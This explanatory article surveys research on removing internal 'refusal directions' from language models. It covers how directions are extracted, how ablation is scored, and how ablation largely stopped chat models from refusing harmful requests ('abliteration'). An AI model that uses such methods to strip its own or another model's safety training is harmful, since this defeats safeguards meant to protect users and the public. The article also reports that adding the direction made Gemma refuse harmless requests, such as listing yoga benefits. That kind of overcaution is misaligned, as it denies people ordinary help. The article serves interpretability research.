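# Removing one or several internal directions from a language model: how the directions are found and what their removal shows

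## What is a direction in a language model, and what does removing it do?

Directional ablation edits a language model's internal states while the model runs. A researcher picks a direction in the space of those states, subtracts the part of each state that lies along it, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. The technique comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Its best-known application is to refusal, when a chat model declines a request that its developers trained it to decline. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction largely stopped a range of open chat models from refusing. Researchers have since asked whether removing several directions works better.

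### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers through which every token passes. At each layer the model represents each token by a vector, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path of these vectors through the layers as a residual stream. The stream begins with the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

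Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer contributes stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this. An edit to the stream therefore reaches every later layer. But a later layer can also write the deleted part back in, so researchers often repeat the deletion at every layer.

A direction in the space of activations is a better candidate for carrying meaning than a single entry of an activation. One could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output, so there is no strong reason to expect the 17th entry, for example, to mean something by itself. In what follows, a direction is a unit vector r, an arrow of length 1 in this space. The component of an activation x along r is the dot product r·x, a single number found by multiplying matching entries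 and adding the results. A large positive component means that x points strongly along r, zero means that x is perpendicular to r, and a negative component means that x points the other way.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept comes from the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it formally: an activation encodes a set of concepts, each concept has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of those vectors. Much interpretability research rests on this hypothesis, which researchers often assume without testing. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives it some theoretical support. Using a simplified mathematical model of how concepts generate text, the paper shows that next-token prediction,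 together with the kind of solution that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) tends to find, favours linear representations. It also confirms some of the theory's predictions in a real model, Llama 2. These results support only a tendency toward linear representations.

Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the linear representation hypothesis also mixes two claims: that every concept occupies a single dimension, and that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions each takes up. He considered the second claim much deeper, and the first has known exceptions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite the days of the week and the months of the year, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) treats as circular structures in a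 plane. A single direction can't capture a circle, so if refusal had a similar shape, deleting one direction would leave part of it in place.

### Why researchers remove a direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to detect whether the model has just read a harmful request. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry a signal correlated with harm, but later parts of the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether models use information that a probe can detect by deleting that information and measuring how the models' predictions changed. It found that a property can be easy to detect and still matter little to the task.

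The full argument takes four steps, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out for the case of grammatical information:

1. Check that the model contains the information.
2. Remove the information and check that performance falls.
3. Check that it falls by more than it does after removal of the same amount of random information.
4. Put the information back and check that performance recovers.

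The third step is easy to skip, but the second proves little without it, because almost any damage to a network can change its output.

The features a probe relies on are not always the ones that most affect a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a model instructed to answer factual questions falsely and a probe that detects truth in its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to sort the features into groups. Ablating features that both weighed heavily in the probe and influenced the model's answer flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Ablating features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the team repeated the test over five random seeds and resamplings of the data, the gap between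 the first two groups was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order stayed the same.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an ablation experiment in the model Minerva-7B on 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer. Ablating the direction of a true/false probe restored the true answer in none of the 25, even though the probe had a real signal, while ablating a direction tied to the false word itself restored it in 11. The sample is small, and the comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, whose accuracy was only about 0.61 in the layers where the ablation took place, against 0.77 at its best layer.

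The same difference appears when researchers add a direction instead of removing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best changes the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A direction that detects refusal well may therefore not be the one that causes it, and researchers need to test this by adding or removing the direction.

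*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing information tests whether it matters to the behaviour, while copying activations from one run of the model into another tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour. For a single direction, the simplest test of the second kind is to add the direction where it was absent.

### Adding and removing, step by step

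Activation addition replaces each activation x with

x' = x + a r

where the number a sets the strength. If r is a refusal direction and a is large enough, the model should start to refuse harmless requests. Directional ablation replaces x with

x' = x − r(r·x)

Removing a unit vector r from an activation x means subtracting the component of x along r: x' = x − (r·x)r. The new component along r is zero, because r·x' = r·x − (r·r)(r·x) and r·r = 1. The part of x perpendicular to r doesn't change, and repeating the ablation has no further effect. Researchers can ablate activations as the model runs or, equivalently, change the model's weights so that no layer's output has a component along r.

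Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation subtracts only the component each activation already has along r. Addition also depends on which way r points and on the size of the step, whereas ablation depends on neither, so r and −r give the same result. Yao and colleagues object on these grounds to the 2024 refusal study, which estimated one vector, added it at its original length, rescaled it to length 1 for ablation, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. They accept that each operation is valid but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than what either establishes. Their objection is best read as a warning about wording. The experimental results still hold, but a line whose removal stops a behaviour and an arrow whose addition causes it are different mathematical objects, and treating them as one thing requires an extra assumption.

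A two-dimensional example shows how a direction is found and ablated. Let A = (5, 2) be the average activation on requests that a model refuses, and B = (2, −2) the average on requests that it answers. The difference A − B is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of A along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. Ablation subtracts 4.6 r from A, which leaves (2.24, −1.68). It subtracts −0.4 r from B, which is the same as adding 0.4 r, and this leaves the same point.

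| Operation | Mean A ends at | Mean B ends at |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Activation addition, a = 5 | (8, 6) | (5, 2) |
| Directional ablation | (2.24, −1.68) | (2.24, −1.68) |
| Affine version | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

When r comes from the difference between the two means, they always coincide after ablation because they differ only along r. Individual prompts may still differ from the shared mean. For example, a request with the activation (6, 2) ends at (2.88, −2.16) because it also differs from its group's mean in the direction perpendicular to r.

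### Zero is not the same as absent

Ablation also moved B in the example, although B was the group without refusal. B moved only 0.4, against 4.6 for A, but the shift was small only because of the numbers chosen. Adding (6, 8) to both means gives A = (11, 10) and B = (8, 6). The gap between the groups is still 5 and r is unchanged, but ablation now moves B by 9.6 to reach the same final point, nearly twice the gap it was meant to close.

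Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, identified the assumption at fault. Plain ablation treats a component of zero as the absence of the concept, whereas typical activations often lie far from zero and the usual level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". Their affine version resets the component to the average of the comparison group:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·B)

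In the toy example, this subtracts 5 r from A, moving it to (2, −2), and leaves B unchanged. After the shift by (6, 8), it moves both means to (8, 6). We can then add a multiple of the full difference A − B, where a multiple of 0 matches the average answered request and 1 matches the average refused one.

Marshall and colleagues tried the method on ten models. In one, plain ablation produced strings of nonsense, while the affine version produced readable text. That model was a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and their inspection of its activations suggested that plain ablation was far too strong an intervention there, though not in Llama 2. The result shows that ablation can change a model's behaviour by pushing activations to values the network never normally produces, regardless of what the direction represents. Because it comes from one unusual model, it does not show that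 plain ablation harms transformers.

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) compared all affine edits that leave no linear correlation between activations and a concept. They proved that plain ablation along the difference of the means changes the activations least, on average, if the activations have a mean of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations between directions. Real activations do not generally meet these conditions. A known formula called LEACE gives the edit that changes activations least without them, by correcting for the mean and the uneven spread. Neither result covers the effect on the model's behaviour. In preliminary tests on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not improve control and often made matters worse.

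### How researchers score the result

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually measure it on harmful requests when they remove a direction, expecting it to fall, and on harmless requests when they add one, expecting it to rise. The simplest way to identify refusals is keyword matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". As they acknowledge, this method does not measure whether a response is coherent or harmful. Gibberish contains none of these phrases, so it counts as a non-refusal even when the model produces it only because ablation has damaged it.

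A judge model is a second language model that reads each response and classifies it. Judges take more compute and catch more cases, but different studies use them to classify different things. Marshall and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a response was a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used one judge to decide whether a response was unsafe and, on a standard benchmark, another to compute the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the judge counts as answered. The term comes from security research, where it measures how well an attack on a model works. The rate depends on the judge and the test set, so a rate of 80% in one study and 60% in another may not reflect any difference between the methods.

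None of these scores measures damage outside refusal, so researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. If p(w) is the original probability of token w and q(w) the edited one, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)), in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, an edit that changes them to 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.02 nats, and one that changes them to 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.51. The most effective ablation by Tiwari and colleagues had an average divergence of 0.11 nats, which they took as a sign of a local change and not a general breakdown. They also checked coherence by counting how many outputs were still a valid "true" or "false", and all of them were.

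Sadeghi and Becker average the divergence over neutral sentences and compare directions only at equal values of it. Otherwise a direction could appear to have more effect only because the experimenter made a larger edit along it. They caution that, in any study using this measure, edits with equal divergence on neutral text may not disrupt a particular task equally. An edit might barely change the predictions for encyclopedia prose and still impair the model's arithmetic.

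## How is a single direction extracted from contrasting prompts?

The direction in the toy example was one group's average activation minus the other's. Researchers usually find directions in real models the same way and call the method difference in means. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares five popular methods for changing a model's behaviour through its activations, and three of them start from a difference in means. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing which prompts to compare, deciding where to read the activations, and checking that the resulting vector has any effect.

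### Difference in means, step by step

1. Build a contrast set. For refusal, this means a group of harmful requests, which the model should decline, and a group of harmless requests, which it should answer.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at a chosen token, at each layer under study.
3. Average the activations within each group. Call the averages μ₊ (with the property) and μ₋ (without it).
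4. Subtract: s = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. Divide by the length of s to get a unit vector: r = s/‖s‖.
6. Every layer has now produced its own candidate. Add or ablate each candidate while the model answers prompts from outside the contrast set, and keep the one with the best effect.

The choice of token matters because a token's activation in these models can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can therefore reflect the whole request, and the model begins its reply from there. Siu and colleagues use that activation in their basic version of the method. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead average the activations of all the tokens in the model's response, because they want to change honesty and compassion throughout a long answer.

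The format of the prompts can change the direction a great deal. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) extracted directions for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions, using seven prompt formats for each. Some formats ended with the answer filled in, and others stopped just before it. Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) Braun suggests that choosing an answer and continuing the text after an answer require different computations, so the activations differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

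The number of prompts is less of a problem. Braun compared directions computed from small random samples with the direction from 500 pairs of prompts. For most of the behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates these figures somewhat, but a few hundred prompts seem to be enough for a stable average.

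### Only the last step tests a cause

The first five steps produce a unit vector from any two groups of prompts. If a researcher randomly splits a set of harmless requests into two groups, their average activations will differ slightly by chance, and dividing the difference by its length will scale it to length 1. The resulting vector has no meaning, but the vector alone doesn't show this. Even when the groups differ in a real way, the steps show only a correlation between that difference and a difference in activations.

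The sixth step intervenes on the model and observes its behavior. Siu and colleagues test candidates from a range of layers, discard any that shift the model's predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed KL divergence, and keep the one that performs best on validation prompts. Herbster and colleagues look for the setting that produces the strongest honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of the normal coherence score. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, uses a method that requires less compute, picking layers by how accurately a classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts there. This selection is correlational, so the study's causal evidence comes from later experiments that ablate or add the directions.

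Picking the best of many candidates also exaggerates the chosen direction's effect, because it scored best on the selection prompts partly by luck. A fair estimate needs a separate set of prompts that were not used in the selection. It also needs the random-direction control from the previous section, because ablating random directions alone doubled the attack success rate in the smallest model that Winninger tested.

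### Other ways to estimate a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which data vary most. If the prompts come in matched pairs, one can take the difference within each pair, d = x₊ − x₋, and find the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v·d)². This average splits into two parts:

average of (v·d)² = (v·s)² + variance of v·d

The first part is largest when v points along the difference in means. The second is large in any direction along which the paired differences vary, whatever the reason. PCA therefore recovers the difference in means if all the pairs differ in much the same way, but may find a different direction if they don't. Standard PCA also subtracts the mean from the data first. For paired differences that mean is s, so this step would remove the difference in means that PCA is supposed to find.

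Siu and colleagues apply PCA to the activations themselves instead of to paired differences. With two groups of equal size, the variance along a unit vector v is then the average variance within the groups plus (v·s)²/4, where s is the difference in means. The resulting direction approaches that of s only if the gap between the groups outweighs the ordinary variation among prompts. PCA also can't distinguish v from −v, so researchers use the labels afterwards to decide which of the two points toward "more refusal".

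Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs activations at random, takes the difference within each pair, and finds the top principal component of those differences. If both members of a pair are drawn at random from the whole pool, the variance of their difference along any direction is twice the pool's variance along that direction. Given enough pairs, LAT should therefore find the same direction as PCA on the same pooled activations. In practice, LAT also places the prompts in a special template, which changes the activations.

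A logistic-regression probe learns to tell the groups apart. It models the probability that an activation belongs to the first group as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and training chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels most probable. The direction is w/‖w‖. An older relative, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), has an explicit solution that makes the comparison with difference in means easy. It takes w proportional to Σ⁻¹s, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, a table of how much the activations spread along each axis and how the axes vary together. LDA thus starts from the difference in means and then turns away from the directions in which prompts of the same group scatter widely.

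Siu and colleagues found that difference in means and its affine variant had the strongest effects on refusal and bias. Their results aren't enough to rank these estimators, because the methods differ in both which direction they find and how they use it, and either could explain a gap in effects. The standard difference-in-means method ablates its direction throughout the model, while the PCA and LAT methods add theirs.

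### When the estimators agree

If the activations in both groups spread equally in every direction, Σ⁻¹ only rescales s, and LDA gives the same direction as the difference in means. If logistic regression starts from zero weights and the groups are of equal size, its first training step also goes exactly along s, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps the final direction close to that.

Herbster and colleagues compared the direction found by a logistic-regression probe with the difference in means for two traits in two models, averaging the cosine similarity over layers. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in the other. For honesty, it was 0.94 in one and 0.80 in the other. The groups overlapped more in the 0.80 case, and they explain that a probe rotates its boundary to classify the overlapping cases correctly.

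A cosine similarity of 0.80 is far above chance for two vectors with thousands of entries, but ablating one of them can still leave a substantial part of the other. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on a direction r, and a researcher ablates another direction whose cosine similarity with r is c. For an activation that lies along r, a share 1 − c² of its component along r survives, which is 2% for a similarity of 0.99, 12% for 0.94, and 36% for 0.80.

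The paper suggests that logistic regression may be better where the groups overlap, since it optimises the separation between them. This is a good argument for using it to classify activations, which the paper's method must do because it uses the probe's boundary to decide which tokens to change. But the argument gives no reason to think that the probe's direction has more influence on the model.

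### Why the best classifier can be the wrong direction

In the toy example from the previous section, the two aims lead to different directions. The difference between the group means was (3, 4), which gave r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that within each group the activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. LDA divides each entry of the difference by the matching variance, so the noisy first axis gets almost no weight. The result is (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.08, 1.00) after scaling to length 1.

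| | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.08, 1.00) |
| Gap between groups, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Distance between the means after ablation | 0 | 2.7 |

LDA classifies much better, but ablating its direction leaves the two means 2.7 apart, more than half of their original distance of 5. Almost all of the remaining gap lies along the noisy first axis, so the behaviour could persist if later layers use that axis.

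A classifier can also put weight on parts of the activation unrelated to the concept. Suppose one entry of the activation contains the concept plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction has weights of equal size on both, while the difference in means points only along the first.

Neither example proves that difference in means finds the direction the model uses. Later layers process an activation through their own weights, which might subtract the noise just as the classifier does. Both estimators are computed only from the activations at one layer and the researcher's labels, without information about how the rest of the model uses those activations. One would therefore expect the best detecting and best steering directions to differ, as Sadeghi and Becker found they almost always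 did.

Probes can also mislead when there are few prompts. If activations have more entries than there are examples, a linear classifier can normally separate any labelling of the examples, even a random one. Braun fitted logistic regression and LDA probes to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, then measured the separation on the same activations. For behaviours that were hard to steer, Braun found that the two groups overlapped along the difference in means but separated cleanly along the probes' directions. This is weak evidence that the probes detected a difference the averages missed.

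### What the contrast set puts into the direction

The difference between the average activations reflects every systematic difference between the two groups of prompts. In the usual datasets, harmful requests also cover different subjects from harmless ones, such as computer security and fraud, and may differ in tone or sentence structure. The extracted direction therefore mixes these differences with whatever leads the model to refuse.

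One remedy is to match the groups more closely. Braun's basic format uses the same question twice and changes only the answer. Herbster and colleagues give the model two prompts that differ only in a closing instruction, which tells it either to report a failure truthfully or to deflect, and collect its honest and dishonest replies. For refusal, a researcher can pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject.

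Matching harmful and harmless prompts by subject should keep subject matter out of the extracted direction. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents refusal and the second represents subject matter. Harmful requests average (1, 3), harmless requests on the same subjects average (0, 3), and general harmless requests average (0, 0). Subtracting the same-subject average from the harmful average gives (1, 0), which is only refusal. Subtracting the general average instead gives (1, 3), which is mostly subject matter.

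Ablating the matched direction moves the average harmful request to (0, 3), where the harmless requests on the same subjects already are. Ablating the unmatched direction moves it to (0, 0), which removes the subject as well as refusal. It also moves the harmless requests on the same subjects from (0, 3) to (−0.9, 0.3), so they lose most of their subject matter and gain a negative refusal component. By this reasoning, both contrast sets should give a direction that removes refusal, but the direction from the matched set should do less damage.

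### Do topic-matched prompts work?

In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic produced directions that were less effective for removing refusals. ("Abliteration" means editing refusal directions out of a model's weights.) Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories, wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects by hand, and extracted one direction per category with a self-organising map, a grid of reference vectors trained to spread over a cloud of data points. A comparison run used 400 general-purpose harmless prompts instead. The unedited model refused all ten test prompts. Removing the directions from the general prompts reduced refusals to zero at six layers, while removing those from the matched prompts never reduced them below nine.

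Four months later, Winninger used 720 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence structure in a classifier that yields several directions, the paper's main method. These directions reduced refusal. The baseline, a single difference-in-means direction, removed much of the refusal in three models and very little in two larger ones. The paper gives the difference-in-means formula for these pairs but does not state outright that the baseline run used them.

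| | Petrov | Winninger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 2 billion parameters and a hybrid design | Five transformers, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Harmless prompts | Written by hand to match each category | Written by a language model to match each prompt |
| Data behind each direction | One category, about 53 harmful prompts on average | 500 training pairs |
| Extraction | One map unit per category | Difference in means and several other methods |
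| Test | 10 harmful prompts | A standard benchmark with two judge models |
| Effect of matched directions | One refusal fewer at most | One direction: large in three models, small in two. Several: large in all but the largest model |

Petrov's explanation for the failure is that matching the prompts cancels their subject matter and leaves a difference too short to have much effect, about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. This makes sense only if the procedure did not scale its directions to length 1, since the original length of a scaled vector has no effect on ablation. The paper does not specify whether it did. Without scaling, a vector a tenth as long removes a hundredth as much, because the term r(r·x) contains the vector twice. The failure would then be an artefact that rescaling could fix.

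Another of Petrov's results makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Petrov also converted the nine matched directions into nine perpendicular ones with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method that normally returns vectors of length 1, and the model still refused all ten prompts. Petrov attributes this to dilution, since all nine directions received the same weight but only the first carries much refusal. But removing extra perpendicular directions weakens the removal of the first only if the procedure divides a fixed total weight among them.

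Noise is another possible explanation. Averages over a few dozen prompts contain random error, and an error of a given size changes the direction of a short difference vector much more than that of a long one. This would affect Winninger's 500 pairs less. But Petrov also measured how well the directions captured the activation differences in 18 separate pairs, each with one refused and one answered prompt on the same topic. The perpendicular matched directions captured 60% and the unmatched ones 69%. Directions that were mostly noise should have captured far less, and the small gap between the two sets does not obviously explain why removing one set eliminated every refusal and removing the other eliminated none.

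The two studies may also mean different things by "matched". One of Winninger's example pairs keeps the sentence structure but replaces the subject completely, so the differences computed from such pairs probably still include some subject matter. If the model's refusals depend partly on detecting a dangerous subject, ablating an unmatched direction would remove some of that information, while ablating a tightly matched one would leave it for later layers to use. Petrov regards the subject-matter part of the unmatched direction as inert, but reports no experiment that ablates it alone.

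The hybrid design of Petrov's model can't by itself explain the failure with matched prompts, because unmatched prompts worked in the same model. The comparison between matched and unmatched prompts was also imperfect, because a classifier flagged many general-purpose prompts as touching on the harmful categories, and the unmatched run used seven directions while the matched run used nine.

Petrov's result is best read as the failure of one procedure on one model, with ten test prompts. It doesn't show that matching ruins a contrast set. Besides Winninger's result, there is one from Herbster and colleagues, who extracted a direction from prompts that were identical up to their last instruction and found that adding it raised honesty substantially. They studied a different behaviour and used a different kind of edit, so their result can't settle the dispute about refusal. To test the question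 directly, one could take one model and one set of harmful prompts, compute a plain difference in means against each kind of harmless prompt, scale both differences to length 1, and ablate them in turn.

### Predicting an unreliable direction

The first five steps return a vector whether or not it works, so Braun looked for ways to predict from the geometry of the activations which vectors are likely to fail. The experiments added each direction to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. The average effect was positive, but the preference shifted the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

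One predictor was how closely the individual pairs agreed. For each pair, Braun computed the cosine similarity between the difference in its two activations and the average difference s. Behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions had larger average effects and fewer questions that shifted the wrong way.

The lengths of the vectors show the same thing. If the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, so s is shorter than a typical d. The typical d was about twice as long as s for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities between d and s of about 0.5 and below 0.25, so even the best directions only roughly described individual pairs.

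The other predictor was how well the two groups separate along the direction. Braun measured this as the distance between the group means divided by their typical standard deviation:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the group means along the direction, and v₊ and v₋ the variances. A larger d′ went with more reliable steering. This fits the geometry, since no single shift suits every activation when the groups overlap widely.

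High agreement between pairs does not guarantee reliable steering, however. When Braun added an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the pairs agreed so well that ten of them usually gave almost the same direction as the full set, yet steering was no more reliable than with the other formats. A likely reason is that every pair now contained the same two instructions, so all the differences shared whatever distinguished one instruction from the other, whether or not it had much to do with the behaviour. Measuring agreement can therefore identify a contrast set whose pairs have little in common, but it can't establish that what the pairs share is the intended behaviour.

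Braun thinks the pattern suggests that some behaviours have no single linear direction, and that better prompts will not supply one. The results are consistent with this, but as Braun acknowledges, they are correlations from one model answering multiple-choice questions. Braun also tested only adding directions, not removing them, and a direction that is a poor common shift might still be a good one to remove.

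## What did the first single-direction experiments on refusal show?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested whether a single difference-in-means direction could switch refusal off and on in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained some to refuse by fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, which trains a model toward the answers raters prefer.

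For each model, the team extracted candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used 32 more of each to choose one. They chose the candidate whose ablation reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, ablating it had to leave predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last layers, where a direction might only represent the first word of a refusal. These conditions excluded any direction that could remove refusal but not cause it before the final test.

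That test used 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. The team ablated the direction at every layer and every token, but added it only at the layer it came from.

### Refusal off and on

The unedited models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a judge model classed as safe from 97% to 15%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain changes of this size. At least 14% of the edited model's answers contained no stock refusal phrase but were still classed as safe. In one such case, a user asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, and an edited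 model explained that it is round.

Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse harmless requests for odd reasons. It declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous, and declined to list English verbs in the present continuous because that would be illegal and unethical. These excuses fit a direction that represents harm, and so leads to refusal, at least as well as they fit one that represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and accept that it may represent harm, danger, or something without a simple name.

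With its refusal direction removed, Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so the edit had not simply blocked the words that usually begin refusals. In another example, when asked which requests it would reject, the edited model named the same ones as the original, but its reasons no longer made sense. These are single examples, but they suggest that the edit acts before the model selects its words and leaves some information about the refusal policy in place.

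### The direction in unedited models

The study also examined the direction in a small, unedited Qwen model. When harmful requests ended with a seemingly meaningless string known to stop refusals, the component along the direction fell to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The component therefore falls when something other than ablation suppresses refusal, though the evidence comes from one string and one model.

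Arditi and colleagues then took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse. In the base models, harmful prompts already scored high along this direction and harmless prompts scored low. The team concluded that safety training reuses an existing direction.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a newer model, OLMo-3. The direction extracted from the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the upper end of the range for comparable unrelated directions (0.07). The similarity did not grow during the later stages of pretraining. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the vector between harmful and harmless prompts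 in the base model is long, the prompts will still be visibly separated along the chat model's direction, even at a cosine similarity of 0.155. Safety training may create most of the refusal direction and reuse only a little from the base model.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because refusal largely stops when they ablate it, and sufficient because refusal appears when they add it.

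In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Suppose either of two signals can make a model refuse. Adding one is then sufficient for refusal, but removing one changes nothing while the other is present. If refusal instead requires both signals, removing either one stops it, and adding one alone does nothing. Running both tests was therefore worthwhile, because passing both is stronger evidence that a direction matters than passing only one.

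Passing both tests doesn't show that refusal has only one dimension. For example, a model could have two detectors, one for violence and one for fraud, and refuse whenever either entry of a two-dimensional activation exceeds 1.5. Suppose violent requests average (3, 1), fraudulent requests average (1, 3), and harmless requests average (0, 0). If the harmful requests are split equally between violence and fraud, the difference in means is (2, 2).

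| Request | No edit | Average direction ablated | First axis ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | (3, 1), refused | (1, −1), answered | (0, 1), answered |
| Fraudulent | (1, 3), refused | (−1, 1), answered | (0, 3), refused |
| Harmless | (0, 0), answered | (0, 0), answered | (0, 0), answered |

Ablating the average direction stops all refusals, and adding (2, 2) to a harmless request causes one. This direction is therefore both necessary and sufficient by the standards of the 2024 study, even though the model has two separate detectors, either of which can trigger refusal. Real models may have a similar structure, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

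In the same example, adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to a harmless request would also cause refusal, so a researcher can't tell from the behaviour alone which vector the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in two real models and five traits, where vectors that point in clearly different directions had equivalent effects on behaviour. The vectors reliably changed the behaviour as intended, but this did not establish what any one of them represented.

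A fall in average refusal is also not enough to show that the direction is "necessary". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a claim that the response to a particular input would have been different if the component had been missing and everything else specified had stayed the same. Ablating the direction at every layer changes much else, because each layer computes its output from the edited result of the layer before. The experiments do establish that one direction is an effective control for refusal in each of these models. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction.

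### Dependence on the system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for the edited Llama 2 models differed greatly with and without their default system prompt, while the rate for the Qwen models changed much less. The table gives the rates in per cent.

| Model | Unedited, default prompt | Edited, default prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
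|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

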